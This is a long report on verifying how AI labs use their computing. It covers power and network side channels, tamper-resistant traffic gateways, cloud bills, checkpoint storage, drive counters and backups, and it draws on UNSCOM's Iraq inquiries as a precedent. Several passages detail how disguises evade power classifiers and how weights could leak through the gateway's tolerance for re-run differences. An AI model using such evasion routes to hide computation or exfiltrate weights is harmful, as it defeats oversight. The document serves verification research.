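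A clamp around the power cable avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used one on an H200 to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models their classifier had not seen. They then tried four disguises. The classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time without having seen them before. It caught the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, until they added a rule aimed at one step of training, which raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. But an inspector would need a clamp on every chip and probably a permanent presence at the site.

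A meter for the whole building would be far cheaper. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rise and fall in power use that repeats roughly once a second as a large training run alternates between calculating and exchanging data. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs with a 1% false alarm rate, as long as the meter took at least two readings a second. A utility meter that reports every 15 minutes averages about 900 cycles into each reading, so inspectors would have to install a faster one. The most effective disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale tests, that disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to train a model equally well.

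These results come only from simulated power data, and the simulated run was easier to detect than the example site's hidden run would be. The simulated run accounted for 90% of the AI load, while the hidden run would draw about a quarter of the site's power, among other jobs with cycles of their own. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026), a modeling study, found that mixing training with inference evens out a site's total power, which would probably make one run harder to pick out. Other machinery with a similar power cycle would also set off the alarm.

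These methods matter most when the lab has logged the hidden run under a false description. If the example site's log listed the 2,000 accelerators as serving customers, it would show 15.12 million busy hours and imply 23.1 GWh, which matches the utility's measurement. The server meters would match too. The power pattern and network traffic might still reveal the false entry, because training and inference look different. If the log instead described the run as a permitted training run of the same size, the power pattern would probably look right too, and inspectors would have to check the run's outputs.

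## Comparing job logs with network traffic and cloud bills

If the example site's log describes the hidden training run as customer inference, the log will still match the electricity records, but network traffic can help inspectors tell training from inference. During training, accelerators exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals, almost entirely inside the building. Inference servers answer requests from outside, so data crosses the site boundary all day, in amounts that rise and fall with demand.

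### Traffic inside the building and across its boundary

Engineers call traffic between machines in a data center east-west traffic, and traffic to and from the outside north-south traffic. The lab's switches carry and count the east-west traffic. A network carrier handles the north-south traffic and keeps its own totals, so the outside record covers the traffic that training affects least.

As a rough example, suppose the hidden run trained a model with 200 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, for a total of 400 gigabytes. If each of the 2,000 accelerators sent an average of 5 gigabytes a second to the others, the switches carried about 39 exabytes (39 billion gigabytes) in 45 days. Copying the finished model out over a 10-gigabit connection would take about five minutes and barely change the carrier's monthly total.

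Unaltered switch counters would easily expose the run, because they would show 250 supposedly idle servers exchanging exabytes. Each cable has a counter at both ends, one on the server's network card and one on the switch, so a forger has to change both. The lab could do this because it administers both machines.

The carrier's totals are more useful for detecting a false label. If each of the 2,000 accelerators had produced 2,000 tokens a second for customers (tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), and each token had been sent in a message of about 200 bytes, they would have sent out about 3 petabytes in 45 days. Real servers are often slower and pack many tokens into one message, so genuine customer traffic could be a hundred times lower, or about 30 terabytes. A training run would have sent no customer traffic.

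Inspectors can compare the carrier's daily volume with the number of tokens in the lab's request log. But a lab could pad its traffic with meaningless data, and the carrier sees only encrypted messages. Some training methods also let groups of machines work separately and combine their results only occasionally, which makes training traffic smaller and less regular. According to Baker and colleagues, it is an open research problem to use the data passing between accelerators to show that a cluster ran only the work its operator claimed.

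### The Oxford gateway

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording boundary traffic in a form that the lab can't change later and inspectors can't read. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the design in April 2026. It places a gateway device on every connection between the data center and the outside world, and the process has six steps:

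1. Incoming data reaches the gateway after the lab's equipment has removed the encryption that protected it on the internet. If the lab also encrypts its internal links, the gateway captures the encrypted data and the lab keeps the keys.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet that a sender can choose freely, such as port numbers, and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Otherwise the lab could hide messages in those choices or in the timing.
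3. A processor computes a hash of the contents of each group of packets.
4. Only the hashes go to the inspectors, over a separate optical fiber. A splitter gives the lab an identical copy, and both sides note when each hash arrives.
5. The lab stores the full traffic for as long as the agreement requires.
6. Inspectors later choose some of the hashes. The lab sends the matching traffic to a secure facility, which hashes it again and re-runs the declared work to see whether it produces the same outputs.

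If enough of these checks succeed, inspectors can conclude that the cluster had little time left for anything else.

The main advantage is that neither side has to trust a processor it didn't supply. Both sides contribute to the random numbers that the gateway writes into packets in step 2, as they do in the draw of server-days. The inspectors rely on the hash processor, but the lab doesn't have to, because it can recompute every hash from its own stored traffic. The lab also runs a small stage that re-times outgoing hashes to guard against the hash processor leaking secrets through timing, and the inspectors check that stage with their own splitter.

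Both sides have to trust the splitters, which are simple pieces of glass that either side can examine. The inspectors also have to trust that data can leave the building only through the gateway, and the design leaves guarding the building to others.

Labs might worry that inspectors could guess the text behind a hash by hashing likely sentences until one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip could do this within a month for meaningful sequences of fewer than seven tokens. They recommend hashing at least ten tokens together.

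Storing the traffic looks affordable. In the worst case, a site with 100,000 accelerators would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes a year, on about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. The example site would need about 31 petabytes for its 90 days, and sensible data management could cut that by orders of magnitude.

The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. Re-runs often give slightly different results, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and a lab could hide data in them. The paper estimates that 200,000 accelerators working at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the example site the limit would be about 2 megabits a second, and the 400-gigabyte model would take about 19 days. Making re-runs exactly reproducible would mostly close this leak, and recent work suggests that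 the slowdown may be small.

A rule on automated research faces a harder problem, because the gateway controls what leaves the building but not what the accelerators compute. An experiment's finding may fit in one sentence that a researcher can remember. A secretly trained model can also stay inside and help develop the next one. The paper acknowledges that covert computing combined with very small signals remains a risk, and says inspectors need other checks on how the accelerators are used.

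Nobody appears to have built the gateway. The paper's Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans packets at that speed, and Frankfurt's stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to capture and timestamp its trading traffic. The authors think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. They also want specialists to attack the design, and that testing will probably matter more than speed.

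### MIRI's random checks

Cankaya, the lead author of the Oxford paper, makes the gateway part of a larger scheme in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The paper is a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. The scheme records everything and checks random samples afterwards. The lab can add a manifest that lists which hashes it claims belong to which requests or files, so that inspectors know what kind of record they are choosing.

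The checks happen inside the lab's own building, so its data never leaves. Three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the lab, one by the inspectors and one by a third party, receive the same data and re-run the same work. They release a result only if all three results match. If the lab can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the traffic matches but the re-run gives a different output, the lab may have described the work falsely or the equipment may be faulty, so someone has to investigate.

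As with the draw of server-days, the lab commits to every record before it learns which ones inspectors will choose, so inspectors need to check only a small sample. If a check always exposes a false record, 300 checks give inspectors a 95% chance of catching a lab that falsified 1% of its records. They need 3,000 checks for the same chance if 0.1% are false. The number of checks doesn't depend on how many records there are, so larger sites don't need more checks.

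These odds apply only to records that exist. If the hidden run sent nothing through the gateway, it has no hash to sample. Cankaya suggests putting taps around groups of a few hundred accelerators, at least for clusters that do inference. The hidden run needed 2,000 accelerators, so its traffic would have to cross those taps constantly. But tapping the fastest links is expensive, and engineers haven't yet shown that simple splitters work reliably at those speeds in real data centers.

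Cankaya also argues that totals, such as the share of computing that went to training, are not enough to show whether a lab is obeying rules on how it uses AI, so inspectors would need evidence of each individual computation. That seems right for a rule about who directs research, but collecting this evidence would require installing new equipment before the period under inspection, whereas carriers already keep totals.

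### What automated research looks like

Research done by agents would leave different records from a single long training run. Suppose the lab used the same 2.16 million accelerator-hours for automated research, and for 45 days 1,000 accelerators ran the agents' models while another 1,000 ran the experiments that the agents launched. If each experiment used eight accelerators for eight hours, the agents would run 375 experiments a day, or almost 17,000 in all.

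A genuine job log would show a few inference servers running for weeks and thousands of short jobs, many of which failed or stopped early. The jobs would start at night and on weekends about as often as in working hours, sometimes seconds after an earlier job finished.

The traffic evidence would be weaker than for the long run. Each experiment fits in one server, so its accelerators exchange data without using the main network. The agents' requests come from machines in the same building, so the carrier sees little of them. Inspectors can still compare reported inference with outgoing tokens. If a site reports a lot of inference but sends out few tokens, it is probably using much of that inference itself, and they can ask what for.

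None of these patterns proves that agents were in charge. A researcher can write a script that submits hundreds of jobs overnight, each with one setting changed. Agents are more likely to rewrite the code between experiments, so the history of code changes may help distinguish agents from scripts, but the lab keeps that history too and could falsify it.

### Agents, decisions and tokens

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post on how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents and how it allocates computing. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. The company also analyzed more than a billion agent decisions that month.

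An inspector can check the number of agents against the number of decisions. August has 744 hours, so 30,000 agents running all month would work about 22 million agent-hours. A billion decisions is then about 45 per agent-hour, or one every 80 seconds, which is plausible for programs that spend much of their time waiting for tests and experiments to finish. This agreement is weak evidence, though, because both figures come from the same company, possibly from the same monitoring system, and it isn't clear that they cover the same agents.

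Estimating the computing used from the number of decisions is harder. If each decision produced 500 tokens, the August total would be 500 billion. Producing that in a month would take 93 accelerators at 2,000 tokens a second each, or nearly 1,900 at 100 tokens a second. Both speeds are believable, depending on the model and how the lab runs it. The model also has to read its instructions and earlier results before each decision, which may take more computing than writing the answer.

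The conversion rate also changes over time. *Our latest work*, a listing from the research group Epoch AI, includes a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity for inference by agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This implies that the same amount of computing could do about 1.8 times as much agent work. If the example site had improved as much and inspectors used last year's rate, more than 40% of the hours they credited to agents could have gone to something else. A site that kept the same chips has probably improved less.

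So the number of agents can't be reconciled directly with accelerator-hours. "Agent" also has no fixed definition, since one may start ten others to help it. Inspectors should ask for daily token counts and measure on site how many tokens each accelerator produces per second, by sending the lab's servers a known batch of typical requests. Suppose they measure 1,000 tokens a second per accelerator. The 1,000 accelerators serving agents could then produce 3.9 trillion tokens in 45 days. If the request log lists only 1 trillion, about three quarters of their capacity went unused or into unlogged work, and the server meters can help show which.

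Outsiders may struggle to interpret such records even with good access. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, see internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so readers can't repeat the analysis. An inspection agreement would have to settle in advance who may see token counts.

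### Reconciling rented computing

When a lab rents its accelerators, the cloud provider usually holds three relevant records. The usage record lists each machine, the account that rented it and the hours it ran. The invoice lists the charge for those hours. The access log shows which account started or stopped each machine, and from what network address.

Access logs may not last long. Amazon's cloud service keeps its standard event history for 90 days unless the customer arranges to store it longer. With a 90-day inspection period, the oldest entries would start to disappear as the inspectors arrived, so the request to preserve records is urgent.

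Once the provider has sent its records directly, inspectors can compare them with the lab's job log in five steps:

1. Add up the accelerator-hours for each account and day.
2. Match each rented machine to the job log by its identifier and running times.
3. Explain the ordinary differences. Providers charge for machines that are starting up or waiting for work, and their billing day may begin at a different hour from the lab's.
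4. Multiply the hours by the agreed prices and compare the result with the invoice.
5. For any machine that is missing from the job log, find out from the access log who started it.

Suppose the lab had rented the 2,000 accelerators for its hidden run at an illustrative price of $2 per accelerator-hour. The run would have cost

2.16 million accelerator-hours × $2 ≈ $4.3 million,

or $96,000 a day. If the lab had also rented the 12.96 million hours in its job log, and ordinary differences came to 3% of those, they would explain about 390,000 hours. The hidden run is more than five times as large.

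A low invoice doesn't prove low use, because the amount a lab pays can differ from the amount it used in several ways.

| Arrangement | Effect on the invoice | Where the run may still appear |
|---|---|---|
| Credits | The amount due may be zero | The usage record, and a fall in the credit balance |
| Reserved capacity | The charge is the same whether the machines are busy or idle | Access logs, and the provider's power and network readings |
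| Reseller | The bill comes from another company and may be a single line | The provider's usage record for the reseller's account |
| Account in another name | The lab receives no bill | Access logs that show the lab's staff or network addresses |

Cloud credits are common because providers use them to attract AI companies, and some providers also own stakes in the labs they supply. Inspectors should therefore start from the hours used, before any discount.

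A hidden run is harder to detect on reserved capacity. If the lab had reserved the 2,000 accelerators for the whole 90 days, it would have owed about $8.6 million with or without the hidden run. If it had also left the machines on, the usage record would look the same in both cases. But the provider runs the building, so it may have power readings and network switch counters that the lab can't edit. Those would show whether the machines were in use.

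When a lab buys computing through a reseller, the provider may know only the reseller, so inspectors have to ask both companies and check that the hours the reseller bought match the hours the provider sold. Labs can also buy inference by the token from another company. Agents that use a model this way add no accelerator-hours to the lab's job log, so inspectors should also ask model suppliers for token counts.

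A provider could look for accounts the lab uses under other names by searching for customers who log in from the lab's network addresses, share its contact details or payment cards, or regularly exchange large files with its known accounts. Some matches will be innocent, such as contractors, university partners or employees with their own projects. An account that spends $96,000 a day should be easy to separate from those, but a lab could divide the work among many smaller accounts and several providers. Each provider can search only its own customers, so inspectors would have to combine the replies, and they would find a provider they had not asked only if it appeared in the lab's payments.

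## Using storage growth, checkpoints and backups as evidence

A long training run keeps writing checkpoints to storage so that it can resume after a failure, whether the lab owns its accelerators or rents them. Inspectors can look for the checkpoints, the space they took up, and the wear that writing them caused on the drives, which remains after someone deletes the files.

### How large a checkpoint is

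A checkpoint holds the model's parameters, also called its weights, and some values that belong to the optimizer, the part of the training program that decides how far to adjust each parameter. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every parameter. The size is therefore

checkpoint size = number of parameters × (bytes per weight + optimizer bytes per parameter).

If a program stores each weight and the optimizer's two averages for it in 4 bytes each, a checkpoint takes 12 bytes per parameter, or 1.2 terabytes (TB) for a model with 100 billion parameters. The finished model doesn't need the averages and often uses only 2 bytes per weight, in which case it fits in 0.2 TB.

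Published checkpoint sizes are close to this. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, lists 105 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters, including 90 GB for the optimizer, and 5.29 TB for a model with 405 billion. Both are about 13 bytes per parameter. For a trillion parameters, MLCommons lists 15 TB, while OpenSFS (2026) lists 18 TB in a later version of the table.

Programs usually split, or shard, a checkpoint into many files, because each accelerator writes its own part. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025) describes hundreds to thousands of files per checkpoint, and in the tests for *DataStates-LLM* (2026) each accelerator's part was 10 to 15 GB. Sharding doesn't change a checkpoint's total size, but inspectors who search for one enormous file will miss it. They should search for groups of similar-sized files that appeared within the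 same few minutes.

Lowering precision from 4 bytes per value to 2 would halve the checkpoint. *BitSnap* (2025) reduces precision and also drops very small values, and *LayerCheck* (2026) saves only selected layers of the model each time. Pruning, which removes parameters that matter little, shrinks the file only if the program stops storing the zeros left behind. Inspectors who know only a checkpoint's size therefore have to guess the size of the model. If they can open the files, they can usually calculate the exact number of parameters from the dimensions of each block.

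### How often runs save checkpoints

Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely loses work when something breaks. Engineers balance the two with a standard formula:

best interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between failures).

StorageNewsletter (2025) gives the example of an accelerator that fails once every 50,000 hours. At that rate, the hidden run's 2,000 accelerators would have had a failure every 25 hours. If each save took 30 seconds, the best interval between checkpoints would be about 39 minutes. According to MLCommons, Meta's 16,000-accelerator training run for Llama 3 failed 419 times in 54 days, a similar rate of roughly one failure a day for every 2,000 accelerators.

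The closest published match to the hidden run is in Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which analyzes 55 days of training a 102-billion-parameter model on 504 accelerators. Lablup makes cluster management software. For the largest models, *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) gives the checkpoint interval that Ling-1T's developers chose using the same formula. *Deep Dive Into Checkpointing* (2026), a presentation by MLCommons and the storage industry association SNIA, calculates how often larger clusters should save checkpoints. In *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, Lockwood (2025) measured the data that reached shared storage in 40 real runs, each on more than 1,024 accelerators. He works for VAST Data, which supplies storage to AI clusters.

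| Source | Training | Checkpoint size | Interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lablup | 102 billion parameters | 1.3 TB | 1.4 to 3.3 hours, depending on the phase | Measured |
| Lockwood | One run, about 800 billion parameters | About 11 TB | 40 minutes | Measured |
| *Every Activation Boosted* | 1 trillion parameters | Not given | 48 minutes | Developers' setting |
| MLCommons | 16,000 accelerators | Depends on the model | 9.3 minutes | Calculated |
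| MLCommons | 100,000 accelerators | Depends on the model | 1.5 minutes | Calculated |
| SNIA | 100,000 accelerators | Depends on the model | 30 to 40 seconds | Calculated |

The measured intervals are much longer than the calculated ones. Lockwood attributes this to labs saving frequently to drives inside the servers, where checkpoints survive most failures, and copying only some of them to shared storage. Inspectors who examine only the shared storage may therefore see a small fraction of what a run wrote.

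### Bytes written and bytes held

On these figures, the hidden run could plausibly have saved a checkpoint every hour. If its model had 100 billion parameters, the lab would have saved 1,080 checkpoints in 45 days and written

1,080 × 1.2 TB ≈ 1,300 TB, or 1.3 petabytes (PB).

If the lab then kept only one checkpoint a day, 54 TB would remain. Every figure would double for the 200-billion-parameter model in the traffic example.

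Many labs keep less than that. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping the last three checkpoints and deleting older ones automatically, which would leave 3.6 TB from the whole run. An inspector who looked only at what the site now holds would miss more than 99% of what the run wrote. The two amounts are linked:

bytes held at the end = bytes held at the start + bytes written − bytes deleted.

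Capacity reports show how much data the lab held over time, and drive counters show how much it wrote. Inspectors can use these records to calculate how much the lab deleted and compare the result with the deletion log. If the lab kept only one checkpoint per day, it deleted 1,035 checkpoints of 1.2 TB each, or about 1.2 PB. A deletion log that omitted those files would fall short of the calculated total by that amount.

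In Lablup's figures from a real site, the 523 checkpoints add up to about 680 TB written, while the storage in use rose by about 510 TB, from 450 TB to 963 TB. The site evidently kept most of the checkpoints, but at least 170 TB of data was no longer in storage by the end. In a much smaller test, *BatchWeave* (2026) compared two runs that differed only in whether they deleted training data once it was no longer needed. Storage never exceeded 9.76 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a GB) in the run that deleted the data, and grew to 34.85 GiB in the other.

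Lablup also found its checkpoints without a job log, by searching the monitoring data for moments when the cluster wrote more than 20 GB a second to shared storage. The accelerators briefly paused at the same moments, so a fast power meter would probably have recorded a dip each time. An inspector could compare the timing of the write bursts, the power dips and the job log, and a forger would have to make all three agree.

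The timing of checkpoints can also confirm individual jobs. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* how a Swiss supercomputing center trained Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The center's scripts wrote a final checkpoint shortly before each job's time limit. At a site that works this way, inspectors should find a group of checkpoint files written just before the end of each such job.

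The total data written at the site is a weaker check than its total electricity use. Lablup's cluster wrote roughly 1 GB of checkpoints per accelerator-hour. At that rate, the logged work at the example site would have written 13 PB, and the hidden run would have added only a tenth more. That increase would not stand out, because an honest lab could triple the data it writes by saving checkpoints three times as often.

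### Wear on the drives

Individual drives give a clearer signal. Microsoft's *NVME_HEALTH_INFO_LOG structure (nvme.h)* documents the counters in NVMe drives, the solid-state type common in AI servers. One records how much data the server has written, in steps of about half a megabyte, and keeps its value when the power goes off. Another estimates the percentage of the drive's life that has been used.

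If the hidden run saved first to the drives inside its 250 servers, each server wrote about 5.2 TB, or 0.65 TB per drive with eight drives per server. That would hardly change a drive's life estimate, since a 3.84 TB drive rated for one complete rewrite a day over five years can take about 7,000 TB. The byte counter would clearly show the writing, though, because a server that sat idle for 45 days should have written little besides its own system logs. If the run saved to these drives every 10 minutes and copied a checkpoint to shared storage every hour, each server would have written about 31 TB.

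*Datacenter NVMe SSD Specification* (Stenfort, Prewitt and colleagues, 2023), written by engineers from Meta, Microsoft, HPE, Dell and Google, sets stricter requirements for data center drives. The estimate of life used may never go down. The drive must also count everything physically written to its memory chips, including writes from its own housekeeping, so inspectors can compare the two figures. An event log must record formatting, erasure, firmware updates and clock changes, along with snapshots of the health counters. These records must survive formatting and purging, although the drive discards the oldest events when the log is full. The NVMe standard makes the event log optional, so other drives may not have one.

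The counters give totals since the drive left the factory, so inspectors need an earlier reading to subtract. They should record every drive's serial number and counters at their first visit. At later visits, a missing serial number is a reason to ask where the drive went.

Fraudsters have already reset counters on hard disks. Heise's *Used Seagate hard disks in circulation as new goods* describes a German buyer whose drives, sold as new, had clean standard counters. A second log, which Seagate keeps on its server drives, showed that they had run for 10,000 and 15,000 hours. Replacements from another dealer had run for 22,000 hours. Seagate confirmed that the standard counters can be reset. According to Tom's Hardware's *Seagate hard drive controversy persists*, fraudsters later altered the second log too, but the hours recorded for each drive's individual read/write heads could still expose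 used drives. Inspectors should compare as many of a drive's counters as they can read, and ask the manufacturer when it made the drive.

### Other storage records

Drive counters show how much data the site wrote, but not which files it wrote or when. The table lists records that can supply these details. The lifetimes shown are typical, and each site sets its own.

| Record | What it shows | Who usually holds it | How long it usually lasts |
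|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity reports | Space in use on each date | Lab's storage team, sometimes the storage supplier | Months to years |
| Snapshots | The files as they stood at one moment | Lab's storage team | Days to weeks |
| Drive wear counters | Total bytes written | The drive itself, in the lab's building | Life of the drive |
| Deletion logs | Which account deleted which files, and when | Storage team or cloud provider | Days to months, if the site keeps them at all |
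| Object-store inventories | Name, size and date of each file in cloud storage | The lab's cloud account | Until someone deletes them |
| Backup catalogs | Which files each backup contained | Backup administrator or backup company | Usually as long as the backups |
| Off-site copies | Older versions of files | Outside storage company | Weeks to years, set by contract |
| Storage invoices | Average space rented | Cloud provider | Several years |

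Storage invoices are little help in finding a run that deleted its checkpoints, because cloud providers charge mainly for the data they are storing. At an illustrative $20 per terabyte per month, three checkpoints would cost $72 a month to store, while renting the accelerators for the run would cost $4.3 million.

A storage supplier may know much more about a lab than its invoices show. VAST, one such supplier, does not observe the accelerators, but Lockwood could sort 85,000 checkpoints into separate training runs by their write patterns. He then estimated each model's size by assuming 14 bytes per parameter, with an error of about 15%. For a 1.2 TB checkpoint of a 100-billion-parameter model, this method gives 86 billion parameters. Inspectors could ask a supplier for the same analysis without going through the lab. The analysis would be less reliable if the lab disguised its write patterns,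 which Lockwood did not test. A lab could also stop sending monitoring data to its supplier.

### Runs that leave little behind

Smaller training jobs are much harder to find. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model a little more, sometimes changes only a small add-on of a few hundred megabytes. Reinforcement learning may also take up little storage. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a limit of two saved checkpoints and a 152 GB model. With those figures, the checkpoints would take up about 300 GB however long the training lasted.

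Research by agents could leave almost any amount of stored data. Suppose each of the 17,000 experiments in the earlier example trained a model with 8 billion parameters. If every experiment saved one full checkpoint, the total would be about 1.8 PB, more than the hidden run wrote. If each kept only 10 MB of results, the total would be 170 GB. A lab could have ordinary reasons for either choice.

New training systems also write less to storage. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps small, frequent updates in the servers' memory and sends full checkpoints to remote storage less often. *PHOENIX* (2026) keeps copies of the optimizer's values in memory and swaps in a spare server when one fails, without restarting the job. *All is Not Lost* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) describes a way to recover without checkpoints by averaging neighboring parts of the model, but tests it only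 on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. A lab that relied on memory alone for 45 days would risk losing everything in a power failure, so it would probably still save some checkpoints. It would also have to store the finished model to use it later, but 0.2 TB is easy to overlook.

Ordinary data can also hide the storage growth from a hidden run. The prepared text for Apertus took up 63 TB, more than the hidden run's 54 TB of daily checkpoints, and the team later moved it to faster storage, which meant writing it again. Video takes up far more space than text. A hidden run could also reuse data that the lab already held for permitted training, so its training data would add nothing to storage.

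The storage a lab uses can differ from the total size of its files. Deduplication stores identical blocks of data only once, so a second copy of a data set may take up almost no space. Successive checkpoints share few identical blocks, because training keeps changing the weights. Storage systems also add extra data to protect against drive failures. Some capacity reports may include these effects and others may not, so inspectors need to know which they are reading. If the lab encrypts its files before storing them, the supplier can see their size and timing but can't distinguish a checkpoint from a video.

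Deleting old checkpoints is normal, and so are gaps in deletion logs at sites that never switched logging on. Inspectors should first ask for the lab's written retention rule and then look for deletions that don't follow it. For example, a rule of keeping three checkpoints would explain a thousand deletions spread evenly over 45 days, but not the deletion of the remaining three and their folder on the day the inspectors gave notice.

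### Backups as a second copy of the past

A backup can preserve a record as it was before anyone edited it. Madoff's monthly tapes, for example, preserved the programs that his staff tried to delete. Backups let inspectors look back only as far as the oldest copy the site has kept.

Suppose the hidden run lasted from day 11 to day 55 of the inspection period. The scheduler logged it, and the lab deleted the entries on day 56. The site backs up its job log every night and keeps each copy for 30 days. When inspectors arrive on day 90, the oldest nightly copy is from day 61, so all 30 copies match the edited log. If the site also keeps a monthly copy for a year, the one from day 30 still lists the first 20 days of the run. Inspectors should therefore start with the oldest copies, preferably ones that another company holds. If the lab ran the job outside the scheduler, no backup of the job log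 will contain it, although backups of the servers' own logs might.

If a backup contradicts the live system, the record changed after the backup was made, provided that inspectors can confirm the backup's date and that nobody has altered the backup. The best confirmation is a hash that the lab deposited with an outsider at the time. The contradiction doesn't show who changed the record or why. An administrator correcting a mistake probably explains a different end time for one crashed job, but the lab would need a much better explanation for the disappearance of 45 days of jobs on 250 servers. File timestamps and database logs may show when the editing took place.

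Missing backups are much weaker evidence. Old copies expire, backup jobs fail without anyone noticing, and few labs would pay to back up every checkpoint when they plan to delete most of them within days. The backup catalog may show that a copy existed and which account deleted it. If copies covering the hidden run disappeared before their expiry dates while older and newer ones survived, inspectors have good reason to investigate, though a damaged tape could still be to blame. An agreement could reduce the uncertainty by requiring labs to keep monthly copies of certain records with an outside company. A missing copy would then break the agreement, whatever the reason.

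## Following purchases, payroll and payments

A lab has to buy or rent its computers, and sellers, banks and tax offices keep records of these transactions for their own purposes, often for years after the lab has deleted its checkpoints. In the 1990s, United Nations inspectors used sales records to break Iraq's four-year denial that it had made biological weapons. Governments later misread the results of the same method and overestimated what Iraq still had.

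After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA dealt with Iraq's nuclear program, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), had to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range over 150 kilometers. Iraq had to declare what it had, and UNSCOM had to check the declarations.

### Iraq's growth medium

Iraq first denied having a biological weapons program, then said that about ten people had done some defensive research. Taylor, a former member of UNSCOM's staff, recalls in *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program* that inspectors visited nearly 80 sites, including drug factories, breweries and dairies. Over several years they found very little hard evidence.

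In autumn 1994, UNSCOM tried to draw up a balance of the equipment and growth medium (the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria) that Iraq had acquired, according to a guide from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The inspectors had learned of a secretive state purchasing body, the Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division (TSMID), and in December they asked a handful of governments about sales of biological materials to Iraq. Israel supplied copies of papers documenting sales of 10 tons of medium by Oxoid, a British company, according to press reports summarized by the news agency JTA.

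The inspectors set out the full comparison in UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995), which went to the Security Council in April. TSMID had imported nearly 39 tonnes of medium in 1988 alone. By Iraq's own figures, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the imports would have lasted them about

39,000 kg ÷ 200 kg a year = 195 years.

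The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for four or five years.

The packaging and types of medium didn't match hospital use either. Hospitals normally get medium in packs of up to a kilogram, because it spoils soon after opening, but TSMID's came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. TSMID also left out the types hospitals use most and bought ones suitable for producing anthrax and botulinum toxin.

Inspectors found 22 tonnes still in storage and asked what had happened to the other 17. Iraq gave several explanations, each of which conflicted with other information.

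| Iraq's explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| TSMID bought the medium for the Ministry of Health, and the quantity and packaging were a one-time mistake | Iraq bought more medium in 1989 and 1990, and the ministry's own import office went on buying the usual small quantities |
| The 17 tonnes went to hospitals in 1989, and riots after the Gulf War destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork | By Iraq's account, none went to regions without riots, such as Baghdad, and nobody resupplied the hospitals from the 22 tonnes in store |
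| Documents showed the medium reaching a ministry store and going out to regional health centers | Iraq admitted that it had "recreated" the documents, and said that the originals no longer existed or were lost |

Taylor more bluntly calls the documents forgeries. The amounts vary slightly between accounts. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, which introduces a paper by the former inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, gives 42 tonnes imported before 1991 and 20 tonnes missing. The difference may come from the purchases of 1989 and 1990.

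Suppliers contradicted Iraq about other orders as well. Iraq denied that TSMID had tried to order anthrax strains known to be suitable for weapons, but a supplier confirmed it. Iraq also denied ordering air filters for the laboratories at Al Hakam, a plant it said made animal feed, but another company had received the order. When inspectors asked for the building's ventilation plan, officials said they had lost that page. Both companies were only potential suppliers, so inspectors should also ask about orders that never led to a delivery.

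### What the defector added

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's banned weapons programs for long periods. His defection in August 1995 led to many disclosures, but Iraq had already admitted to having a biological weapons program five weeks before he left.

According to Taylor, the evidence about growth medium came to light in March 1995, just as at least two members of the Security Council began pressing to lift the trade sanctions on Iraq. The evidence convinced them that Iraq was hiding a major program. At the end of May, Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, offered to deal with the biological question in late June if the prospects for ending sanctions looked good. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for an offensive program. It denied putting any of them into weapons, and repeated the denial in a written declaration on 4 August.

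UNSCOM's October 1995 *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation*, which has the same title as the April report, gives the dates of what followed. Hussein Kamel left Baghdad on 7 August and reached Jordan the next day. On 17 August Iraq withdrew its two-week-old declaration and admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Three days later, an Iraqi general directed the inspectors to a farm, where they found more than half a million pages of documents in a locked chicken house. UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, met Hussein Kamel only after that, while travelling home through Jordan. Iraq had apparently decided to disclose this information before Hussein Kamel could.

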